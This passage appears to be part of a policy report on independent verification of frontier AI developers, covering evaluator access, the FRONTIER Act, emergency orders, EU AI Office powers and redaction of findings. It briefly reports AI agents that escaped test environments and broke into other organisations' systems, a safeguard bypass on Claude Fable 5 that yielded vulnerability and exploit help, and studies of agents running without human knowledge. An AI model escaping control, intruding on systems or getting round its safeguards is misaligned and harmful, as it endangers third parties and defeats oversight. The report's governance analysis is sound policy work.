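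This is impressive for a voluntary arrangement, and a developer that has agreed to cooperate will probably explain its systems better than one responding to a legal demand. But the announcement describes access to models and does not mention a right to read incident records or question staff. The time available may also be short, as the technology site TNW reports that a planned mandatory 90-day review became a voluntary 30-day window. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House finalised a framework for the testing in August 2026 but had not published it by September. Outsiders therefore could not judge whether the terms were adequate.

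Developers can also withdraw their consent to testing. Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to Britain's AI Security Institute in September, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). A month later, The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, reported that the Trump administration had asked American developers not to give the institute new models before release, and had then changed its mind. It is unclear whether that request explains Anthropic's refusal. Either way, even a well-funded public institute with excellent staff could lose access to a frontier model without anyone breaking a law.

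Private evaluators negotiate with each developer separately. Brundage and colleagues report that the resulting contracts are usually confidential and that developers can heavily influence the timing and scope of the work. Sometimes the public doesn't learn who the evaluator was. Evaluators may also lack access to the most important system. In METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face incident, the investigators could not query the main model involved.

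The embedded evaluators of autumn 2026 have much better access. Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, desks and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Such access does not guarantee clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research and found that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations. Both METR's and Anthropic's researchers remained significantly uncertain.

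OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, including METR, Apollo and the interpretability company Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the "employee-level" access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. That term is vague, because most employees can't see everything. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see.

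### Access by right

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. A bank cannot remove its supervisors, but Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has there.

Under the National Bank Act, a federal examiner may look into all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers and agents under oath. Regulators can issue subpoenas, and anyone who corruptly obstructs an examination can go to prison for up to five years. Most banks must undergo a full on-site examination every 12 or 18 months, and the largest have examiners working there permanently. In return, a bank that gives its regulator a legally privileged document can still withhold it from everyone else, and federal employees who leak trade secrets commit a crime. An AI statute would need similar rules for private verifiers, because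 a developer risks losing privilege over any document it shows them.

Examiners with a legal right to records can still miss problems if they don't look for them. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on derivatives trades in London while dozens of federal examiners were working inside the bank. A Senate investigation found that the bank had left data on the trades out of its regular reports to its regulator, which was slow to notice. An AI verifier with a right to "all records" could make the same mistake if it waited for the developer to send records.

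Section 5(e) of the FRONTIER Act, in the July text before the U.S. House of Representatives, would give a licensed verifier (IVO) access rights about as broad as a bank examiner's, but without the power to question people under oath. A very large developer would have to provide, on request and in good time, unredacted materials, records, personnel, systems and any other information reasonably necessary for the assessment. The assessment would cover catastrophic risks from released models and from those used only inside the company. The developer could impose only reasonable security and confidentiality rules, narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The IVO would have to describe any material limit on its access in its report.

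Enforcement is slower than the wording suggests, because the clause sets no deadline for a reply and an IVO cannot subpoena a developer that refuses. It can refer the matter to the US Attorney General or participating state attorneys general, who may seek a court order or a penalty of up to $1 million for each day of the violation. That maximum is about a fifth of daily revenue for a developer just over the bill's revenue threshold. For one earning $50 billion a year, it is less than 1%, so a court order would matter more than the penalty. Congress could speed up enforcement by setting a deadline of perhaps ten days and sending disputes to a fast, independent arbitrator. It could also add computing power to what developers must supply, since a right to "information" does not clearly cover it.

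The European Union can also demand access to models, but it gives that power to a public authority rather than to a private verifier.

### Trade secrets and security

Developers have good reasons to limit access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some safety information could help malicious actors, and that details of computing and training are commercially sensitive. Someone who stole a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, could remove its safeguards. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which outsiders with only ordinary query access extracted training data or copied a model's abilities. A small verifier serving several developers would be an attractive target for spies. Export controls and privacy law may also restrict who can see certain material.

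These are mostly arguments for controlling how a verifier sees sensitive material. A developer can provide a locked-down laptop, or require the verifier to read sensitive files in a secure room on its premises. Verifiers could also use "clean teams", as companies do when negotiating a merger. These are small groups who may see a rival's secrets but take no part in decisions where they could exploit them. Another option is a secure enclave, hardware that can run the verifier's tests on the developer's model without showing either side the other's secrets. This would stop the developer from learning the test questions and training on them. According to Brundage and colleagues, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have tried such a system, but only on small models that were not in commercial use.

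Limits on copying are more troublesome. For the yearly compliance audit, the July text of the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives lets a developer restrict note-taking, require the auditor to read materials on site, and forbid the auditor to keep or remove them. An auditor who leaves with no notes can't easily defend a finding that the developer disputes a year later, and another team can't check the work. IVOs are better placed because the bill requires them to keep their supporting materials for at least five years. For compliance audits, a sensible compromise would be to store the auditor's working papers at the developer's offices in a sealed archive that only the auditor and the regulator could open.

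### Signs that access was too thin

A reader can often spot weak access from the report itself. These are the signs to look for:

- The verifier tested one version of the model, shortly before release, and never saw it without safeguards.
- The developer selected the records and the interviewees, or a manager attended the interviews.
- Nobody confirmed that the tested model was the one the public uses.
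- The report makes a claim about the whole company but leaves out models used internally.
- The verifier ran out of time or computing power before finishing its planned tests.
- The report doesn't list what the verifier asked for and failed to get.

Failing to disclose a refusal is probably the most serious of these problems, because a reader who knows what was refused can allow for it. Financial auditors who cannot get enough evidence must qualify their opinion or decline to give one. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to go further and draw adverse conclusions when a developer withholds access without adequate justification. If the developer of the biological weapons filter refused to let anyone examine its internal models, the verifier should say that the claim is unproven for those models and that the refusal counts against the claim.

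## Deciding what happens when a verifier finds a danger

Suppose the verifier in the last section finds that the biological weapons filter fails. Someone must then decide whether the developer has to repair it and whether people may keep using the model in the meantime. The verifier could decide, since it knows the evidence best. A regulator could instead decide after reading the verifier's report, or might first need to persuade a judge. A body that can only make recommendations can still get problems fixed, as the NTSB often does, but only if the recipients are willing to act.

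### The order that took Fable 5 offline

In June 2026 the US government stopped a frontier model without any law written for that purpose. On 9 June Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public, and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a few trusted cybersecurity partners. Researchers at Amazon then got around Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities. According to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), Amazon reported this to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was already following Mythos because large banks planned to use it.

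On 12 June the government used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model. Sources told Axios that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, and argued that a narrow bypass was no reason to recall a product with hundreds of millions of users.

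The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days later. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company had by then found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. The company trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless coding requests. Anthropic had a strong incentive to play down the danger, although it reports that researchers at the government's testing centre, CAISI, agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extremely strong.

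The government may have been right to be cautious, since the model had been in public use for only a few days. But Anthropic received no written reasons to rebut and no list of conditions for ending the order. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later wrote that officials had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Bove 2026, Fortune). That is a much vaguer test than whether a model could cause a disaster. The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to DW.

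### What Anthropic and OpenAI proposed

Anthropic and OpenAI published plans for federal regulation in the same month. Anthropic's plan would let the government block a dangerous model, while OpenAI's would let it only advise.

In its Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) offers a range of options for blocking or deterring the release of dangerous models. In the most detailed one, an agency would read the developer's risk reports and an independent evaluator's review of them. It could act if it found any of four failings:

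1. The developer has not completed or published the required reports and evaluations.
2. The evaluator was unqualified or had a stake in the result.
3. The evaluator had too little time or access to do the job properly.
4. The developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe even with the safeguards running.

The agency could then seek fines or a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixed the problem. In extreme cases it could seek limits on models already in use. Anthropic also suggests ways to restrain the agency. The agency might have to sue for each of these remedies, though perhaps it could act temporarily in an emergency until a court ruled. It might also be allowed to act only on the four failings, never on its own assessment of the risk.

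That last restriction would probably have prevented the June order, but it makes the agency depend heavily on the evaluator. If a qualified evaluator with good access missed a danger, the agency could do nothing, even if it had classified intelligence that the evaluator lacked. Under the framework, government evaluators could eventually supplement or replace private ones. Letting a finding by CAISI count as an evaluator's finding would solve most of this problem, and the agency would still have to produce a technical assessment before acting.

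OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not block the release. The developer would decide whether to release the model and would have to publish the findings and its response. On the five-step scale of authority, the highest step CAISI would reach is demanding an answer.

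If CAISI missed its legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. This protects developers from a slow agency, but a president or Congress could weaken the check by understaffing CAISI. The blueprint also says that democratic governments must ultimately determine the safeguards, which is hard to reconcile with letting the developer overrule the government's evaluators. OpenAI argues more convincingly that a new institution should build expertise before taking on more responsibility. An agency that can't yet tell a serious bypass from a trivial one shouldn't decide alone which products to withdraw.

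OpenAI's position became somewhat tougher in September. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, called for mandatory national rules and shared standards for when development should slow or stop. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, he backed parts of the FRONTIER Act six days later, the first time OpenAI had supported a federal mandate for third-party assessments. OpenAI's blueprint had already called for yearly audits, and supporting audits does not commit the company to supporting the bill's power to stop a model.

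### From finding to follow-up in the FRONTIER Act

The July text before the U.S. House of Representatives sets a timetable for what follows a report by an IVO, the licensed verifier that a very large developer must hire. If the IVO reports that the biological weapons filter is too weak, the steps are:

| Day | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| 0 | The IVO sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time |
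| 14 | The developer tells the IVO which recommended fixes it has made or intends to make |
| 21 | The IVO gives a signed opinion on whether those steps are adequate |
| 30 | The developer sends the Under Secretary a follow-up report that includes this opinion, and publishes the original report with redactions |

The day 14 and day 30 deadlines run from the day the developer receives the report. The IVO has seven days to respond to the developer's plan, so its opinion would come sooner if the developer answered early. Sending the report to the developer and the regulator at the same time makes it harder for a developer to have it toned down before the regulator reads it, as Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi did with PwC's report. A developer could still pressure the IVO while it drafts the report.

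An IVO must report at least every six months. If new information overturns an earlier finding, the IVO has seven days to send a supplementary report, and the developer's response must reach the Under Secretary within 21 days instead of 30.

The bill is weaker on what happens after day 30. The developer must describe its fixes, but the section on IVOs does not expressly require it to carry out the ones the IVO recommended. The Under Secretary could order another assessment to check whether the developer had. The Under Secretary's regulations must also cover "circumstances mandating corrective action", which could fill the gap. However, that phrase appears among the licensing rules and may apply only to IVOs. As written, the bill might allow a developer to reject the same recommendation every six months without paying a fine, provided the danger was not imminent. Congress could fix this by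 letting the Under Secretary turn a recommendation into a binding order after day 30, with a right of appeal.

### Emergency orders

An IVO must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours of concluding that one exists, so a nervous IVO could delay the referral by continuing to look for certainty. The Secretary doesn't have to answer a referral and can issue an order without one.

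The Secretary would first issue a provisional order, which takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. The Secretary must normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, but can skip this if there is no time. The order lasts at most 45 days. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must hold it and reach a decision within 30 days of the request. At the hearing the Secretary must show the developer the evidence and prove that it supports the order. But an official chosen by the Secretary may run the hearing, so the department would be judging its own decision.

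If the developer loses or doesn't ask for a hearing, the Secretary can issue a final order with written findings. The order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it with a new finding. Until the final order is issued, the developer can challenge the decision in federal court only on constitutional grounds. A model could therefore be offline for 45 days before a judge considered whether the danger was real. The suspension of Fable 5 ended after 18 days, so under this bill it could have begun and ended without any ruling on the evidence.

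In other respects the bill is a big improvement on the June order. The Secretary could restrict a model for certain users or purposes only, for example by blocking one dangerous function and leaving the rest running. Each order must state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary must lift it once the developer meets them. Orders would also cover modified versions and later models that learned substantially from the original's outputs, so a developer couldn't avoid an order just by relaunching the model under another name. Congress would receive a copy of each order within three days. The Secretary must publish final orders but need not publish provisional ones, so the public might not learn why a model had become unavailable.

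The bill's definition of an imminent catastrophic risk needs work. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in one of several listed ways. The bill treats such a risk as imminent if it is "present or impending", which, read literally, covers almost any such risk that exists today. Congress could define "imminent" more usefully as likely to cause harm before the ordinary 30-day process could deal with it.

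The bill also requires the Secretary to prepare a technical assessment before a final order, but only once the Secretary has published relevant methods for making one. A Secretary who never published any methods would never have to do the assessment. The bill should require an assessment for every final order.

Other bills would give this power to different bodies. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). It would also require developers to maintain the ability to slow or shut down their models, without which an order could be useless. In the Senate, Brian Schatz and Mark Warner have proposed a permanent AI Safety Board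 inside the Commerce Department, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026).

### What refusal would cost

Under the July text, a developer that refused to give an IVO access for 30 days could owe up to $30 million, at $1 million a day. A court could set a higher total if it counted each refused request separately. The bill's revenue threshold for a very large developer is $5 billion over 36 months, so $30 million is 1.8% of average yearly revenue for a developer that only just meets it. A company hiding a serious problem with its main product might choose to pay the penalty rather than give access.

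The penalty for defying an emergency order is ten times higher, so 30 days of defiance could cost $300 million, or 6% of the threshold. Anyone who wilfully breaks an order could also face up to ten years in prison, which executives would probably take more seriously. The Schatz-Warner bill would set fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day, so a 30-day violation could cost $7.5 million, which would hardly deter a frontier developer. Anthropic proposes penalties that rise with repeated violations and with the developer's global revenue, which would affect large and small developers more equally.

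### The European AI Office

In the European Union, one public authority can both require fixes to a general-purpose AI model and take it off the market. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on these models since 2 August 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, lists the office's main powers. It can demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model (Article 92), require corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101). The measures can include restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, so a private verifier could do the testing without having the power to give orders.

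Fines for developers of general-purpose models can reach 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum would be $1.5 billion. Under the FRONTIER Act, the same developer would owe that much only after refusing an IVO access for more than four years.

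The AI Act also lets outside experts start the process, through a scientific panel independent of the developers. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU, it can send the AI Office a "qualified alert", a warning with reasons. The Commission can then open an evaluation but doesn't have to. The alert is much like an IVO's referral, except that the panel members don't work for the developer they are warning about. They also lack an IVO's standing access to the developer's records, though they can ask the Commission to demand information they need.

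So far the AI Office has mostly asked for information. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mills dates the requests to 1 September and says they went to more than 30 companies. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). The Commission appears not to have ordered a recall or fined a model developer by early December.

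The most important test concerns the agents that escaped over the summer. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the AI Office documents about incidents in which their agents broke into other organisations' systems. The office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report from October. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers the incidents. One likely difficulty is that its rules on general-purpose models apply to models on the EU market, while these agents escaped from the developers' test environments. A law that covers models only after release would miss some of the worst risks, so the FRONTIER Act's coverage of development and internal use is an advantage.

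Staffing is another limit. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when its powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The office also has no verifier working inside each developer to warn it early. According to 高, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post.

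| | Anthropic's most detailed option | OpenAI's June blueprint | FRONTIER Act, July text | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can require a fix | An agency, perhaps only through a court | Nobody; CAISI recommends | The Commerce Secretary, as a condition for ending an emergency order | The European Commission |
| Who can stop a model | An agency, perhaps only through a court | Nobody outside the company | The Commerce Secretary | The European Commission |
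| What justifies a stop | One of four listed failings | Does not apply | An imminent catastrophic risk | A breach of the Act or serious concern about a systemic risk |
| Where the developer can object | A court, on a fast track | Does not apply | A departmental hearing, then a federal court | The EU's courts |

### Why a private verifier should not give the order

In the United States, a law that let a private verifier stop a model by itself would probably raise constitutional problems. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the biggest coal producers help set wages and hours for the whole industry, objecting that private companies would be regulating their competitors. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins*, the Court upheld a scheme in which private coal boards proposed minimum prices and a government commission could approve,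 reject or change them.

Courts still apply roughly this distinction. A private body may gather facts and make proposals, but a public official must make the final decision. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a fund for telephone and internet subsidies even though a private company calculated how much money it would need. The Court found that the Federal Communications Commission still made the decisions.

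The timing of the official's review also matters. FINRA is a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under SEC supervision. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), the federal appeals court in Washington blocked it from expelling a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court considered immediate expulsion probably unconstitutional, because the firm could go out of business before the government reviewed the case. A verifier that could immediately switch off a developer's main model would face the same argument. The law is less clear for milder powers, and appeals courts have disagreed about how far a private authority may go in enforcing horse racing rules.

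The FRONTIER Act is fairly safe legally because an IVO can only report, recommend and refer, while the Secretary gives the orders. Congress would take more legal risk by banning the release of any model without an IVO's certificate, since refusing a certificate would have the same effect as a stop order. A quick government review before each refusal took effect would make such a rule easier to defend. The Court's objection in *Carter Coal* to competitors regulating one another is also a legal reason to keep people with shares in rival developers out of the verifier's decisions.

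These limits apply to powers granted by law. A developer could still agree by contract to let a verifier pause a release, but if the model was valuable enough, the developer could break the contract and pay damages.

### Weighing false alarms against delay

Suppose a suspension would cost the developer and its customers C, and the disaster it might prevent would cost H. Let r be the chance that the disaster would happen if the model stayed in use but not if the government suspended it. Counting only these costs, a suspension is worthwhile if

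r × H > C

If C is $500 million and H is $1 billion, r has to exceed 50%. If the disaster would cost $100 billion, r only has to exceed 0.5%. Nobody can estimate r this precisely for a new model, but the comparison shows why the scale of the possible harm should affect how much evidence the government needs. It is also a reason to prefer narrow orders. If blocking one function would remove the danger at a cost of $20 million, r only has to exceed 2% for the $1 billion disaster and 0.02% for the $100 billion one.

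The Fable 5 case also shows why r must refer to harm that the suspension would prevent. If an attacker could get the same help from another company's model, switching off Fable 5 would achieve little. Adam Gleave, who runs the research organisation FAR.AI, told Axios that "you're only as safe as the least safe model on the market." But letting every developer excuse itself by pointing to its rivals would be no better. The FRONTIER Act does not count information that is publicly available elsewhere as a catastrophic risk, unless the other source is an AI model. That seems right, but if several models share the same dangerous ability, the Secretary should act against all of them together.

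Some of the disagreement about r could be settled in advance. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for bypasses of a model's safeguards. It would score how much new ability a bypass gives an attacker, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. Regulators could adapt such a scale for emergency orders, but they should set the cut-off themselves rather than leave it to the companies. A developer would then know beforehand what kind of finding could take its model offline.

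Delay is more dangerous in some cases than others. There may be a few days to argue about a weak filter, but an agent that is breaking into other companies' systems could finish before an IVO has drafted its referral. Only the developer can react in time, so the law should require it to monitor such systems and be able to shut them down immediately. Once a developer has published a model's weights, an order can't retrieve the copies. Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Axios that there will always be pressure to finish pre-release checks quickly. She would prefer to assess each company's most capable models regularly, perhaps every quarter, whether or not the company plans to release them.

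Courts can also act quickly. A federal judge can grant a temporary restraining order within a day, and the order normally lasts up to 14 days. Congress could let the Secretary suspend a model immediately but require a judge's approval to extend the suspension beyond two weeks. This would cut the longest period without court review from 45 days to 14. A judge may struggle with the technical evidence, but can appoint an expert and can certainly notice if the government has no evidence.

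Earlier court review would also help against political misuse. An administration in a dispute with a developer, as the Defense Department was with Anthropic in early 2026, could threaten a suspension to win concessions that have little to do with safety. When the June controls ended, Anthropic said it would give the government expanded early access to new models, a team of its staff and a large amount of computing power for testing. These commitments may all be sensible, and some continued earlier work, but an outsider can't tell how freely the company made them.

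The FRONTIER Act is meant to prevent another order like the one in June. Emergency orders under the Act would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, according to the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. A developer could sue to block any other attempt. The administration might get around this by giving a different reason, such as espionage, so judges would have to examine an order's actual purpose.

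A friendly administration could also protect a developer by ignoring an IVO's referral. The bill does little to prevent this, because only the Secretary can issue an emergency order, and the Secretary doesn't have to reply to a referral. Congress could require the Secretary to answer each referral in writing within 72 hours, the same deadline the IVO has for making one, and to send the referral and the answer to the committees that would receive an emergency order.

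## Deciding what the verifier may publish

An official who ignores a verifier's warning takes a bigger political risk if the public can read the warning, and so does a developer that rejects a recommended fix. A developer that controls publication can escape this pressure without disputing the finding, by editing the report until the problem looks minor, delaying it until a newer model has replaced the one tested, or ending the project before there is anything to publish. Rules on payment and shareholdings don't prevent this, because the developer can do all of this without influencing the verifier's judgement. A verifier that expects cuts may also soften its own draft.

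### Full reports, redacted reports and bare verdicts

Suppose again that a verifier has defeated the biological weapons filter. It could send the regulator a full report, including the prompts that worked. It could publish a version without the prompts or the developer's trade secrets. Or it could announce only that the developer had failed.

Publishing only a verdict protects secrets best, and it works well for products with settled tests. A toaster buyer doesn't need the laboratory's notes, because the safety standard is public and another laboratory would probably get the same result. Frontier AI has no such standard. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and argues that standards can't develop while everyone has to rely on opaque judgement. If a verifier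 publishes only "pass", other researchers can't find weak steps in its reasoning.

Giving the full report to the regulator alone also has a poor precedent. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared 74 trials in the files of the US Food and Drug Administration with their publication in medical journals. The agency considered 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the other 36, 22 were never published, 11 were published as successes, and only 3 were published without being presented as successes. A doctor reading the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, when the agency's figure was 51%. Doctors were prescribing the drugs without evidence that the regulator already had. Businesses choosing an AI model would be in much the same position, so the public needs its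 own version of the report.

### The dispute over embedded evaluators' reports

In September 2026 Anthropic's Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" days later. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had nonetheless sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two unnamed people familiar with the talks said the companies feared that embedded evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. One said the proposals included having company employees watch the evaluators and barring an evaluator from being embedded at one company while working at another. An observer could make staff less candid in interviews, and an exclusivity rule could leave a small evaluator dependent on a single developer.

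According to Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over evaluators' reports until at least 5 October, but by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before decide for themselves what to publish. It keeps a right to review and approve reports from new firms while those firms learn how its models work. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports. It usually removes secret details, and evaluators can say when the cuts are large.

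Anthropic's exception is understandable, since a newcomer could misread the evidence or accidentally reveal a secret. But newcomers are also the evaluators least able to resist an unreasonable edit. Fact-checking would deal with the errors without giving the company a veto. Anthropic also acknowledges that there is no standard yet for how embedded evaluators should report their findings.

### How redactions affected METR's reports

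METR's earlier contracts required it to submit some evaluation reports to the developer for approval. METR got better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission. None of the four companies could veto the joint report, but each could withdraw silently at any point before approving the use of its confidential information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company joined and then left. METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions.

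METR also admits that its need for good relations with the companies affected the report. It objected to relatively few redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Each decision may have been reasonable, but together they show that a developer can influence a report without a veto.

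By November METR could say whenever Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended significantly on it. In its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR stated its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic's reason is plausible, because rivals would want to know how it speeds up its research, but on this subject the trade secrets and the evidence of risk are largely the same information. Anthropic had said in October that evaluators would share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" with the public, but readers of this assessment got the conclusions without most of the evidence.

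The same METR team had read both versions of a risk report that Anthropic issued in August. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how they differed. The public version put the speed-up at "not yet by a factor of 2". The private one gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97 and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. It agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If METR had not been free to publish that disagreement, readers would have had only the more reassuring public version.

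Redaction rights have not stopped METR from publishing bad news. In May, METR (2026) published its view that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its own conclusion that the risk was very low. A developer can also restrict a report by limiting the questions investigators may ask, which readers won't notice as they would a redaction. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers conducted the outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, spending six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the researchers' report.

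### Illinois's SB 315

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, became law in 2026. According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, it requires frontier developers to undergo an independent third-party audit every year and sets rules for access and for keeping and publishing the results. The Transparency Coalition is an advocacy group that offered input on the bill's wording.

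Developers must also publish a safety framework, follow it and update it every year. The framework must cover how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, protect their systems from attack and govern themselves internally. They must produce a transparency report before deploying a new or modified frontier model, and summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments. When the framework and the audit results are both public, readers can compare what a developer promised with what it did. A legal duty to publish also helps the auditor, because the developer can't remove it by contract.

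### Redactions under the FRONTIER Act

The July text before the U.S. House of Representatives follows a similar outline but has separate redaction rules for the yearly compliance audit and for assessments by an IVO.

| | Compliance audit | IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer may redact | Trade secrets; cybersecurity; risk-prevention mechanisms; matters of public safety or national security; anything another law requires it to withhold | The same, except that personal information replaces the last item |
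| Limit on the cuts | None stated | Only as far as reasonably necessary |
| Explanation to readers | The character of the redaction and a justification | The same |
| Official review of a dispute | None stated | The Under Secretary decides within 30 days |

"Risk-prevention mechanisms" is the most worrying item. The biological weapons filter is such a mechanism, so a developer could argue for removing almost everything the verifier wrote about it. The reasonable necessity test should prevent this for IVO reports, but the bill does not apply that test to compliance audits.

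Only the Under Secretary, the Attorney General or a participating state attorney general can request a review of an overbroad redaction. The IVO knows best what was removed but can't request a review, though it can refer a violation to the Attorney General. The Under Secretary may read the unredacted report in private before deciding. The bill doesn't expressly require the developer to restore the text if it loses the review, but the Attorney General could seek a court order and the bill's daily penalty. The developer has 30 days to publish and the Under Secretary has another 30 to review, so readers might wait two months for text that the developer wrongly removed.

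A larger gap is that the bill requires the developer to publish the IVO's regular reports, but not the supplementary reports that correct them. A developer could therefore leave a favourable report on its website for months after the IVO had told the government that the report was no longer valid. The bill also doesn't require the developer to publish the IVO's opinion on whether the developer's fixes are adequate. Journalists couldn't get either document from the government, because the bill exempts both from freedom of information requests. Congress should require the developer to publish both, under the same redaction rules as the regular reports.

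The developer also publishes its own "high-level summary" of the findings, which is all that most people will read. The IVO should write it.

### The unpublished federal testing framework

Governments can be secretive about verification too. The executive order that set up the voluntary federal review of frontier models in June 2026 gave officials 60 days to write a framework for it, including which models qualified. On 4 August the White House reviewed a draft with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, but had no plans to publish it, according to *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that more than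 two dozen organisations from the left and right asked for the framework's release in September.

The government has a good reason to keep its test questions secret, since developers could train their models to answer them. That reason doesn't apply to the rules on which models qualify, how long testing takes or what counts as a serious danger. If those rules stay secret, outsiders can't tell whether the government treated two developers alike, and passing the review means very little. The secrecy was also one-sided, because developers could comment on the draft while independent researchers could not.

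### The PCAOB's twelve-month rule

American audit regulation uses the threat of publication to get problems fixed. When the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects an audit firm, it publishes the errors it found in particular audits, without naming the companies audited. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the board's criticisms of the firm's quality controls stay private if the firm addresses them to the board's satisfaction within 12 months. Otherwise, the board can publish them.

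Audit firms seem to have some reason to fear publication. *PCAOB Quality Control Inspection Reports and Auditor Reputation* (Nagy, 2014) found that smaller firms lost market share after the board released such criticisms. Firms that fail to fix known problems may also lose clients for other reasons, so the release probably doesn't explain all of the loss.

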